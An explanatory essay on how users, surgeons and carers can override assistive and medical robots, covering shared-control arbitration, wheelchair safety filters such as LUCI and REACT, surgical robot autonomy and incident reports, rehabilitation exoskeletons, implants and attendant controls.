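Releasing a stop button should not start the device moving again. Restarting should take a separate command, because the user may have released the button by accident or to reach for something else.

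Vorndamme and colleagues list several signals that could restart a robot after a collision, including a time limit, a command from the user or another program, and a touch. A time limit is a bad choice after a deliberate stop, because the device could restart while the user is still coughing. A touch is little better if someone's hand is trapped, because struggling to get free could restart the arm.

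The person who stopped the device should normally decide when it restarts. If the user stopped it because she changed her mind, she should be able to restart it without calling a carer, ideally with the same input she used to stop it. If a companion stopped it because he saw a danger she could not see, she should have to wait until he agrees that the danger has passed. But he should not be able to restart the device after she stops it just because he thinks she is being overcautious.

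After a fault, the device should also have to pass a self-test. The ReWalk runs one when it starts up and stays disabled if a component is not working. This prevents a faulty exoskeleton from standing its wearer up. But if the exoskeleton fails while the wearer is standing, it still has to lower them, so the manual buttons that fold its legs have to work without the main computer.

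## When user and device steer at the same time

A stop button is designed for a user and device that take turns. Under shared control, both shape the same movement at once, so there may be no distinct moment when the user overrides the device. If a man pushes his joystick left while his wheelchair steers right, the chair's direction depends on how the software combines the two commands. In *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control*, Losey, McDonald and colleagues call this arbitration. They define it as the mechanism that assigns control of a task to the human or the robot, and illustrate it as a knob. Override depends on whether the user's command can still prevail when the knob is turned towards the device.

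### Adding two commands together

The simplest kind of arbitration is blending:

u = (1 − a)·(user) + a·(device)

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and a is the device's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose −1 means full left and +1 means full right. If a is 0.6 and the user pushes fully left while the device steers fully right, then u = 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The wheelchair turns right, and no joystick position would turn it left.

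The user can overpower the device only if the user's strongest command times the user's share exceeds the device's strongest command times its share. If both can command the same maximum, the device's share, a, has to stay below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel out. If the user is too weak to push the joystick more than halfway, a has to stay below one third. Designers can also cap the device's command instead of its share. With a at 0.6, the user could still win if the device's command were limited to less than two thirds of full speed.

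Even when the user's input outweighs the device's, the machine may move too slowly. If the device's share of control, a, is 0.4, a user pushing fully left against a device steering fully right moves the machine left at only a fifth of its top speed. A robot arm that covers 10 cm in 0.4 s at top speed would then take 2 s.

When the device's share of control, a, is below 0.5, the user has more control than the device but still can't override it, because the device keeps resisting. A better rule would cut a to zero once the user has opposed the device for, say, half a second, and keep it there until the user asks for help again. The user could then override the device with the joystick without having to overpower the motors.

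Blending can also produce a movement that neither the user nor the device commanded. If the user steers 30 degrees to the left of a pillar and the device steers 30 degrees to the right at the same speed, averaging the two commands equally sends the wheelchair straight at the pillar at 87% of that speed.

### How confidence sets the device's share

The device's share of control usually depends on how confident it is in its guess about the user's goal. The software keeps a list of possible goals, such as a cup and a plate, with a probability for each. Each joystick command raises the probability of the goals it fits and lowers that of the others. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) illustrates this with two goals, where confidence is the difference between their probabilities and assistance rises in proportion to confidence. If the cup has a probability of 0.8 and the plate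 0.2, confidence is 0.6.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm whose share of control started at 0.4 and could rise to 0.8. The share rose only when the software was more than 60% confident in its estimate of the user's goal, and it increased as the hand approached that goal. By their formula, a fully confident robot has more than half the control once the hand's distance from the goal is less than about 63% of the workspace's diagonal. Within that distance, the robot would overrule a user steering directly against it unless the steering also changed the software's estimate.

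Letting go of the joystick gave this robot complete control. That is convenient for a user who trusts the robot's guess, but people stop an ordinary powered wheelchair by letting go. Someone who released the joystick in alarm would be giving the robot control of the movement.

Users also have trouble telling which goal the device has inferred. Twenty people tried the system in a simulation with two goals close together. With ordinary assistance, in only 38% of trials did they think the robot had understood them, and they correctly identified the goal it had inferred in 54%, barely better than chance. Both figures rose to at least 96% when the robot chose movements that clearly pointed to one goal. On a real arm, tested with 15 people, these clearer movements took 12% longer but reduced joystick effort by 27%.

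Clearer movements make it easier to notice when an override is necessary. But Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the device is confident in a wrong guess, which is when the user most needs to be able to override it. A clear movement would help the user notice the mistake sooner, but the user might have only a fifth of the control to correct it.

### How a wrong guess locks the user out

This kind of confidence only compares the listed goals with each other. Suppose the list contains a cup and a plate, but a woman is reaching for her phone. Her first command fits both goals badly, but it fits the cup ten times better than the plate. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the software gives the cup 91%, and after three such commands, 99.9%. If the device's share follows its confidence, the arm takes almost complete control and carries her hand to the cup.

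*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration with a simulated Jaco arm. When the user steered toward a goal that was not on the software's list, the probability the software assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. Under a scheme that divided control according to that probability, the user's share of control fell to 0.

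Their remedy was to measure how well the user's movements fit even the best match among the listed goals. If the fit is poor, the user gets full control. Eleven people tested this with a keyboard on three tasks: reaching a listed goal, reaching an unlisted one, and pouring from a cup, which was also unlisted. For the unlisted tasks, the method took significantly less effort than ordinary blending and was about as good as no assistance. For the listed goal, it helped about as much as ordinary blending. Ordinary blending sometimes forced people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring.

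This is a good solution because the user gets control back without asking. But, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, a very unsteady operator heading for a listed goal could look like someone doing something new. The arm might then withdraw its help from a person with a tremor, who needs it most. Their participants were aged 20 to 30 and most had a technical background, so the study can't show how often this would happen.

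Even when a device has guessed the user's goal correctly, it can be hard to redirect if the user changes their mind. Aronson and Short (2024) show in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* that a common form of goal inference accumulates evidence without limit, so changing goals takes effort proportional to the effort already spent on the first one. Someone who has steered towards the soup for ten seconds before noticing that it is boiling might need about ten seconds of steering elsewhere to change the device's guess.

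They propose letting old evidence fade. If each update keeps 90% of the accumulated evidence, seven equally strong commands for the other goal are enough to bring the odds back to even, however long the user pursued the first goal. At ten updates a second, that would take 0.7 s.

Aronson and Short also found that some movements were impossible whatever the user did. In the method they analysed, the user's command only changes the device's guess about the user's goal, and the device alone chooses the movement. In a simplified model without obstacles, an arm outside the region enclosed by its goals always moves towards that region. If every goal is on the table, the user cannot make the arm pull back from it. They compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control.

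A command to retreat should therefore bypass the device's guess about the user's goal. Users should keep this command even though they sometimes choose badly, as when the user in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) guides a robot arm to an unstable grasp.

### Training a device that people override

Frequent overrides can make it harder for a device to learn to share control by trial and error. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) describes a simulated timber-harvesting machine that was rewarded for cutting and storing trees and for staying close to its operator's commands. In one test, the operator's action replaced the software's with a probability of 80%. Training became much more difficult, and the software learned a worse rule for choosing actions.

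Yousefi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the rewards they had designed and what the human might care about. Another likely reason is that most outcomes followed from actions the software had not chosen. Designers could record which actions the user overrode and avoid crediting the software with the results that followed.

The finding is a weak argument against overrides on assistive devices. Users would be unlikely to keep a robotic arm they had to overrule four times out of five, and the simulated overrides came at a fixed rate rather than in response to mistakes.

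### Better performance with less felt control

Users can lose the feeling of control even when the device has the right goal. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can with a joystick. The software was given the target and blended its own command with the user's. Its share of the combined command was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants were not told which. Participants then rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

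As the device's share of control rose, the hand took a shorter path and people rated their sense of agency lower. Over 120 trials, the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52. Because the device's share affected both, this doesn't show that a shorter path itself makes people feel less in control. In some trials where the device had a high share, the path was close to the shortest possible and the agency rating was still above neutral.

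Unlike the arm that Liu and colleagues tested, this arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick. People felt less in control even though letting go always stopped it.

In the second part of the experiment, participants used a dial to set the device's share of control while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 0.5, and in 54% of trials the average setting stayed near there. In about 20% it was near full autonomy, and in 5% participants chose no help. They didn't adjust the dial in two thirds of the trials. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting position influenced these choices and that adjusting the dial took too much attention, so a dial is more useful for choosing a level of help beforehand than for overriding the device during a task.

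Collier and colleagues also found that agency ratings tended to be lower when the arm's direction differed more from the joystick's. A device can measure the angle between the two directions continuously, so it could reduce its share of control when the angle stays large. The researchers caution that people with disabilities may experience agency differently, so the finding needs testing with the intended users.

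### Safety filters

A safety filter passes most of the user's commands through unchanged and alters only those that would lead to a forbidden state. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted motor racing, presents a filter designed to change the driver's actions as little as possible. This amounts to a constrained choice:

minimise |u − user|², provided that u is safe

The filter selects the safe command nearest to the user's. One way to define "safe" is with a control barrier function, whose value is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter limits how quickly that value can fall.

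A wheelchair that must stop 0.3 m before a staircase could limit its speed towards the stairs, in metres per second, to its distance from them in metres minus 0.3. It could go at 1 m/s from 1.3 m away and 0.2 m/s from 0.5 m away, and it must stop at 0.3 m. If the user asks for 1.5 m/s from 1.3 m away, the nearest safe command is 1 m/s. A command to reverse away from the stairs passes through unchanged.

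The user cannot override such a filter by steering, however hard or long they push, because their command affects only which safe option the filter selects. In blending, a strong enough user command can override the device's if *a* is low enough.

A safety filter can restrain the device as well as the user. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) blends the user's and device's commands, then applies a filter to the result. If a wrong guess about the user's intent locks them out of control, the filter can still keep the arm from hitting the table.

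But a filter can't be more reliable than its sensors. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, in which faulty sensor data and a fixed assignment of control led to repeated unwanted interventions, with catastrophic results.

### A wheelchair that limits its user

LUCI, an accessory for powered wheelchairs, works much like a safety filter. Its radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras check eight zones around the wheelchair for obstacles and drops. Ten times a second, LUCI updates the strongest command it will pass on in each zone.

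LUCI has an override. Its safety report in Mobility Management (2021) says, "Override makes sure the user always wins in a disagreement with LUCI." Pressing a button near the joystick suspends the protection for 20 seconds, or until the user presses it again. The report gives ordinary reasons to use it, such as pushing a door open with the footplate, getting close to a van's dashboard, or pressing the wheelchair against another surface for a safe transfer.

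In the company's tests, LUCI always slowed the wheelchair as it approached a detected stationary object and stopped it before contact about 95% of the time, according to Mobility Management. Drop-off protection was more than 99% effective. About 4% of the time, an experienced user would have to press the override when there was no real obstacle. If that meant 4% of manoeuvres, someone making 100 a day would need the button about four times.

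The override also helps when LUCI breaks. According to Mobility Management, the wheelchair stops if it detects a fault in the protection system, and the user can then turn LUCI off and keep driving. This is a sensible safe state because a broken sensor does not leave the user stranded.

### The REACT study

*A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) adds a steering algorithm called REACT to LUCI, because slowing a wheelchair down does not get it round an obstacle. The researchers avoided guessing the user's goal because blending the user's commands with the device's can cause deadlock or unpredictable behaviour when the guess is uncertain.

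REACT acts only when the user commands a speed above LUCI's limit and that limit has become low. It then compares 21 directions within 60 degrees on either side of the one the user chose, and scores each on how much speed LUCI allows there and how close it is to the user's choice. The wheelchair moves in the highest-scoring direction, no faster than the user asked.

The scoring puts more weight on safety, so the result isn't quite the safe command nearest to the user's. With the published weights, the wheelchair would turn 60 degrees away from the user's direction if LUCI allowed about 42 percentage points more speed in the new direction. Such a turn could help near a wall but confuse the user in a doorway.

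Users can't override REACT with the joystick, but they can switch it off. Switching LUCI off also switches REACT off, and users can turn REACT off alone through a tablet or an external switch. They could choose between a button that left it off until they pressed again and one that paused it for 30 seconds.

The study planned five sessions in a busy hospital for each of four experienced wheelchair users. They drove through doorways, on ramps, beside a bed and around moving obstacles under three conditions: with no assistance, with LUCI alone, and with LUCI and REACT together. One man, who used switches in his headrest, completed only one driving session because the test wheelchair could not meet his seating needs. The table shows safety incidents for the other three men, with clinicians' scores for driving skill out of 100 in brackets.

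| Participant | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS, joystick | 3 (91.3) | 3 (92.4) | 2 (90.2) |
| Spinal cord injury, sip-and-puff | 16 (84.0) | 9 (88.9) | 3 (96.0) |
| Cerebral palsy and impaired vision, joystick | 33 (49.3) | 4 (84.0) | 7 (78.7) |

Assistance made a large difference to the two men who had the most incidents without it. REACT's own contribution is less certain. It seems to have helped the sip-and-puff user, but the man with impaired vision had three more incidents with it than with LUCI alone. Chance could explain a difference that small, since there were so few participants and they did each task only once per condition in a session.

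All three rated their comfort with REACT at 7 out of 7 by the last driving session, even though it changed their commands more than LUCI did. The man with impaired vision also rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT, but his ratings implied he would do the tasks less often with it. Loke and colleagues suggest that the unexpected turns disoriented him, and he later preferred a setting that redirected him less.

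Two of the four participants chose to drive on a van ramp, a task their caregivers normally did for them, and said they felt confident doing so only with the assistance, which prevented some movements. The main results cover incidents, skill and comfort, but not how often anyone used an override button or whether it worked in time.

### Taking over during an automatic journey

Other smart wheelchairs drive to a destination by themselves and let the user intervene on the way. Wheelchair users want a way to override the computer, according to the University of Michigan's *Merging autonomy with manual control for wheelchair users* (2025). Parikh, Grassi and colleagues tested an earlier example, the Smart Chair, with volunteers who did arithmetic while crossing a room (*Integrating Human Inputs with Autonomous Behaviors on an Intelligent Wheelchair Platform*, 2007). The user could take the joystick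 at any time, for instance to stop at a water fountain, and the chair resumed the journey when the user let go.

The override was only partial because the software could modify a joystick command that conflicted with the destination, and collision avoidance stayed on even in manual mode. The table shows results from 43 volunteers. The researchers could not test the wheelchair with disabled users.

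| Mode | Average time | Participants who felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 68.5 s | 40% |
| Automatic, with joystick interventions | 78.1 s | More than 90% |
| Manual | 70.5 s | More than 90% |

Being able to intervene restored participants' feeling of control, and this mode took fewer than half as many joystick actions per minute as manual driving. But it was also the slowest mode, and slightly more than half of the participants found it more frustrating than driving manually. Parikh and colleagues noticed that people tended to take over near obstacles, after the automatic system had brought them closer than they would have driven themselves. They then drove slowly and set off the collision avoidance more often. An automatic wheelchair could make takeovers easier by staying farther from obstacles than its own steering requires.

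REACT leaves more of the journey to the user than the Smart Chair does, because it has no destination of its own. The Smart Chair saves more effort, so someone who tires quickly might reasonably prefer it, as long as the chair stops steering toward its destination when they take the joystick, instead of combining their steering with its own.

### When the user should get through

The case for a filter without an override is strongest at a staircase, where a wheelchair can tip over the edge before its user reacts and the fall may be fatal. A spasm or careless press of an override button could also switch the protection off.

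The case for letting the user override the filter is strongest when contact is harmless or staying put is dangerous. A filter that keeps a wheelchair at least 30 cm from every surface also prevents its user from eating at a table. In a fire, a wheelchair user might need to push past a fallen chair to get out, but the filter would stop them because its constraint accounts for the harm of the collision and not the harm of remaining in the building.

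Speed can help separate these cases. A wheelchair and user weighing 200 kg carry about 225 joules of energy at 1.5 m/s but only 4 joules at 0.2 m/s. Users should therefore be able to override a collision limit at very low speed, unless a person is in the way. Slowing down does much less to make a fall down the stairs survivable, so overriding drop-off protection should require a separate, more deliberate action. It should still be possible, because the only way out may be over a low kerb.

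LUCI's button suspends collision and drop-off protection together. Someone who presses it to reach a table and then drives away at 3.5 mph could travel about 30 m before drop-off protection returns. Mobility Management gives that as the medium speed in LUCI's tests. Suspending only the limit that is blocking the user, and restoring it once the wheelchair has moved clear, would let her reach the table without losing drop-off protection.

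## When someone other than the user holds the override

Someone else may have to override a device when its user is unconscious, doesn't know what an implant is doing, or can't judge whether a movement is safe. A wheelchair user can press a button when the chair steers wrongly at a doorway, but a patient under general anaesthetic can't notice a surgical robot's mistake, so the surgeon has to hold the override.

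Someone who overrides a device on another person's behalf needs an effective override, like a user, but also has to act in the interests of the person the device affects. A surgeon doesn't feel the cut, and a hurried carer may be more concerned with finishing lunch than with whether the woman using the feeding arm has had enough.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgeons still control robotic operations in hospitals (Nordqvist, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, 2026). Most surgical robots copy the movements of a surgeon's hands at a console. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorts 49 robots with FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023 into five levels of autonomy. The descriptions below also draw on *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review that uses the same scale.

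| Level | What the robot does | What it leaves the surgeon | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's hands | Every movement | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs preprogrammed actions for one task | Choosing the action, supervising, stopping | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan | Approving the plan, supervising, stopping | 3 |
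| 4. High autonomy | Performs whole procedures | Occasional intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | Nothing | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair for transplants.

A robot's autonomy level doesn't show how well the surgeon can override it, and reviewers don't always agree on the level. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine carries out a programmed sequence once the surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot, the TSolution One, at level 3. Under either label, the surgeon has to watch the cutter and stop it if it goes wrong.

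*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an older scheme that divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. This scheme is more useful for override because it shows who is supposed to be monitoring. With the TSolution One, the robot generates and executes the plan while the surgeon monitors. Watching a machine that nearly always cuts correctly makes people slow to notice errors.

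Lee and colleagues note that surgeons limit the risk from robots at levels 2 and 3 by deciding which automated actions to allow, but they doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots. Their doubt seems justified, because approving a plan before the first cut does not help if the robot then departs from it.

### How a surgeon takes control back

With a level 1 robot, a surgeon can usually stop the instruments by keeping their hands still. Consoles typically have a clutch, which disconnects the hand controls from the instruments, and an emergency stop. On the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, the instruments also freeze when the surgeon's head moves away from the viewer. If the robot stops responding, the team can withdraw it and finish with hand-held instruments, a change surgeons call conversion.

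Halting a surgical robot leaves its instruments inside the patient. A gripper holding a bleeding artery closed should keep holding it, but one pulling on the bowel should probably release the tension. The robot therefore needs a safe state for each instrument and task.

Override is easiest when the robot controls only a camera. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that held the camera during an operation on a pig while surgeons worked with hand-held instruments. The surgeon alternated between moving the camera by a handle and letting it follow the instruments. Someone standing at the operating table can grab the handle at once, and a badly aimed camera does no direct damage.

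A surgeon at a console depends on software even for manual control. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes an operation in which a veterinarian used remote-controlled arms to free a pig's gallbladder. The robotic part lasted 32.5 minutes, including 3.7 minutes when data from the robot stalled and the team had to restart the software. The researchers left the stall out of their movement analysis, which is reasonable for measuring how smoothly the arms move, but those minutes matter most for the patient because the veterinarian had lost control of the robot.

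*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) also reports long pauses. Remote-controlled humanoid robots removed the gallbladders of two pigs, and the team paused five times, for more than three minutes each, to recalibrate or reposition them. Neither operation needed conversion. A planned pause is much safer than a stall because the surgeon can choose a moment when nothing is bleeding.

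### What recent experiments report about human corrections

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known autonomous result, in which a robot completed, without human intervention, part of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders tested. The organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

The robot still made mistakes. One part of its software watches the operation and gives instructions in words, such as to move the left gripper closer, and another part turns them into movement. The project's website, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), shows the first part correcting the second when a clip applier aimed at both tubes instead of one. "Without human intervention" therefore means the robot corrected its own errors. A person still has to correct any error the robot doesn't recognise.

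The researchers want people to be able to intervene by speaking. According to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025), the robot responded to voice commands during the operation. This is hard to reconcile with eight runs without intervention, unless the spoken guidance came at other times. Speech is a good way to redirect a gripper that is waiting in the wrong place, but it is too slow to stop scissors that are already closing.

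Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, had a robot remove the appendix from four live rabbits. They trained it on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four other rabbits with ordinary instruments. In each test, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

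| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the removal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the robot's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time the robot applied cutting current | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |

In the first three rabbits, the surgeon didn't touch the instruments between the handover and the end of the cut. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over a robotic arm in an awkward position, and a guard on the joints stopped it before the learned software could act. The surgeon finished by hand, and all four rabbits survived the week of observation.

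The phase keys were a large part of the surgeon's control. Software meant to recognise the phase from the video matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. If the software had set the phase, the robot might have tried to cut before lifting the appendix. To switch on the current, the robot also had to request it twice in a row with the jaws closed, and an operator had to have enabled it.

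A surgeon who can take over at any moment may still do so too late. The instruments could move at up to 50 mm/s, and the arms took 85 ms to begin responding to a command. A surgeon who reacted in 0.53 s, as the surprised participants in Sugimoto's experiment did, would stop an instrument moving at top speed about 3 cm too late, which is a large distance inside an animal as small as a rabbit. Nobody needed to take over from the learned software during the three operations, so they didn't test how well a takeover works. Three successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed one operation in three would still succeed three times in a row about 30% of the time.

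The robot was supposed to abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point through the abdominal wall. Yee and colleagues found that it exceeded this limit that day only while a person was controlling it remotely. People may have been doing the more awkward movements, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and autonomous control, but it is a good reason to leave such guards on when a human takes over.

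### Reports of robots moving by themselves

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from reports to the FDA's database of medical device problems. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, though the device didn't necessarily cause them.

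They classed 1,078 reports (10.1%) as "unintended operation" of instruments. These included 52 injuries and two deaths. The category covers movements that started without a command or that the surgeon couldn't stop, but it also covers instruments that didn't work or that the robot didn't recognise. The number of uncommanded movements is therefore somewhere below 1,078. (The paper's abstract gives 8.6%, which matches the 919 cases that reporters filed as malfunctions.)

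In 93 of the 1,078 cases, the team switched to another technique, and in 31 they restarted the system. If all 1,078 had happened during surgery, that would be one report for about every 1,600 operations.

Moon, Coccoluto and colleagues (2023) reviewed 236 reports from 2018 to 2021 on robots for spine surgery. The most common event was unexpected movement of the robotic arm, with 11 reports. Surgery was delayed in 161 cases, so a failure usually meant more time under anaesthetic.

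A more recent and much larger study, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), found 66,651 reports for an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations between January 2015 and June 2025. For every 100,000 operations, there were 55.2 reports of injury, 3.1 of death and 21.8 of conversion. The earlier totals work out to about 80 injuries and 8 deaths per 100,000. The 15.9 million probably includes operations outside the United States, which is one reason the lower rates don't show that the robots became that much safer.

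Reporting is also incomplete and uneven. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated a malfunction rate of 0.46% of operations from the reports, while the average rate in hospitals' own studies was 3%. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. The number of reports rose after bad publicity and after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices.

The biggest gap in the incident reports is how often an override worked. If a robotic arm drifts and the surgeon freezes it before it touches anything, there may be nothing to report. An analyst who counts only reported cases will therefore overestimate how often overrides fail. Robots could fill this gap by recording every emergency stop and what happened in the seconds before it.

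Alemzadeh and colleagues describe in detail a report of a takeover that probably came too late. During a robotic chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot entered an unrecoverable error state. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of converting to another technique. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide holding the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also point to poor training and troubleshooting, so the surgeon's choice was only one cause. The robot had stopped safely, but the team didn't have a good plan for what to do next. Agreeing before surgery on how long to spend troubleshooting would make it easier to decide when to convert.

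### When a therapist holds the kill switch

Patients are usually awake when they use a rehabilitation robot, but a member of staff often controls the off switch. HEXORR, a motorised exoskeleton that opens and closes the hands of stroke patients, is a typical example. *Development and pilot testing of HEXORR* (Schabowsky, Godfrey and colleagues, 2010) describes tests with nine healthy people and five who had had strokes, in which the experimenter could shut down both motors at any time.

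Before each session, the experimenter opened the participant's hand manually, asked about pain and watched for signs of discomfort. If opening the hand fully hurt, the experimenter could use a screen to reduce the robot's range of motion. The experimenter could also limit the robot's speed, and metal stops kept it from bending the fingers too far back. These precautions matter because language problems are common after a stroke, and a patient may not be able to say "stop" quickly.

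Relying on a second person to stop the robot adds a delay. If the robot starts to hurt, the patient has to feel it and react, and then the experimenter has to notice and press the switch. At 40 degrees per second, the speed in one of HEXORR's friction tests, an extra half-second lets the fingers move another 20 degrees, a quarter of their 80-degree range in the device. The participants had unimpaired left hands, so it would have been sensible to give them a switch as well.

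Cutting the power also makes HEXORR much harder for a weak hand to move, because its motors normally cancel out most of the weight and friction of its parts. Opening the device takes at most 0.2 newton-metres with this help and 0.45 to 0.8 without it. After a kill switch cuts the power, the hand is still strapped in, so the therapist has to release the straps.

The robot could also override the patient. If someone's fingers began to close during an exercise meant to open them, the motors held them in place. After three attempts to open the hand further, the experimenter had the motors finish the movement. This helped because many people bend their fingers after a stroke when they try to straighten them. Schabowsky and colleagues found that it considerably increased their range of movement. But a participant who closed their hand because it hurt would have met the same resistance, so the robot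 needs another way to detect a refusal.

### Implants that act when the patient can't

An implant works without a therapist present, and the patient may be asleep or unconscious when it acts. Patients have very different amounts of control over three common types of implant. The table describes typical devices, but individual models vary.

| | Defibrillator | Adaptive brain stimulator | Automated insulin delivery |
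|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether to pace or shock the heart | How strongly to stimulate the brain | How much insulin to give |
| How fast | Seconds, including charging | Milliseconds to minutes | Usually every five minutes |
| What the patient can change | Usually nothing | On or off, and small adjustments | Meals, extra doses, pausing, manual mode and many settings |
| What needs a clinician | Detection settings, turning shocks off | The permitted range, the brain signal it follows | The prescription, and usually the starting settings |
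| If the patient is incapacitated | Acts anyway | Carries on within its limits | Can reduce insulin and sound an alarm |

An implanted defibrillator is designed to work when the patient can't respond, since a dangerous heart rhythm can make someone faint within seconds. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016) describes the patient as "out of the loop", with no control over whether the device delivers a shock. It cites observational studies in which up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks because the device misclassified their heart rhythm. That figure is a share of patients and doesn't show what share of shocks were unnecessary.

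A patient who is awake and feels well while the device charges has useful evidence that it is wrong, and a veto could spare them a painful shock. But some people stay conscious at the start of a dangerous heart rhythm, when they may already be confused, and a mistaken veto could kill them. Leaving the decision to the device is therefore justified, provided that clinicians work to reduce false alarms.

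Staff can suspend shocks from most implanted defibrillators by holding a magnet over the device until they want the shocks to resume, which is useful in an emergency department when a device keeps misfiring. A clinician can turn the shocks off for longer with a programming unit. This matters for people dying of another condition, because the defibrillator may otherwise shock them repeatedly in their last hours. These patients need to decide whether to have the shocks turned off while they can still communicate their choice.

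An adaptive brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease typically tracks a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that is linked to symptoms. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing website, says that such systems can make a decision in under 10 ms. At that rate, a stimulator would make at least 25 decisions in the quarter of a second that a prepared person takes to press a button, so no one could approve each decision.

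Harm may develop much more slowly than the controller makes decisions. The essay warns that a controller that keeps learning could drift unnoticed from its tested behaviour. It proposes that clinicians approve a safe range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths, with a review whenever the device leaves that range. Clinicians could also restore an earlier version of the software.

Both proposals are good, but they depend on somebody noticing a harmful change. A change that stays inside the approved range wouldn't trigger a review, even if it made the patient reckless. A relative may notice this before the patient or the doctor does, so clinics should give relatives a way to report it. This is safer than giving relatives an off switch, because stopping stimulation suddenly can bring back severe symptoms. Restoring the old software can't undo what the patient did in the meantime, such as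 spending their savings.

**Insulin delivery.** Automated systems read a glucose sensor and adjust the flow of insulin from a pump. Users have far more control than defibrillator patients, but stopping the pump doesn't quickly correct an overdose because insulin keeps acting for several hours after it enters the body. Suppose a faulty sensor reading makes the pump give a man three units too many, and one unit usually covers 10 g of carbohydrate for him. He can pause the pump to prevent further delivery, but he also has to eat about 30 g of sugar to offset the extra insulin.

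Low blood sugar can also make him too confused to do that. Many systems reduce or suspend insulin when they predict a low, and some can alert a relative's phone, but they can't give him sugar. If he passes out, someone else has to give him glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. At that point, the effective override belongs to whoever is in the house and knows where the glucagon is.

Some implants could offer a choice about how much the patient is involved. Kellmeyer and colleagues imagine a device that shows the patient's seizure risk as a traffic light, from green for no risk to red for high risk. A patient on a ladder who saw yellow could climb down. Others could blame a patient who didn't act on the warning, just as they could blame one who didn't use a veto. Interviews suggest that people with epilepsy may reject such warnings if their daily routines are disrupted.

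### Carers with a second set of controls

Many powered wheelchairs can have an attendant control, a second joystick at the back for a carer. It is useful when the user is tired or the chair has to go up a ramp into a van. Depending on the model, a switch passes control between the joysticks, or the carer's joystick takes priority.

Overriding a powered wheelchair can protect the user or confine them. If a carer stops the chair because the user hasn't seen an approaching bus, the user would almost certainly agree with the decision a moment later. If a care home turns off its residents' chairs after supper because it is short of staff, the effect is much the same as tying a walking person to a chair. The user might be equally safe physically in both cases.

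An override by a carer is protective when it responds to a specific danger, restricts the user no more than necessary and ends when the danger does. It becomes restraint when it keeps someone from doing what they want after the danger has passed, or mainly for other people's convenience. Even a well-meant restriction can become restraint. A son who limits his mother's wheelchair to walking pace after a crash may be protecting her that week, but if the danger has passed and the limit is still in place a year later, he is restraining her.

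A diagnosis alone shouldn't determine who holds the override either. Giving a carer permanent control of her chair would keep the woman with dementia away from the stairwell, but it would also prevent her from leaving a room where someone is shouting at her.

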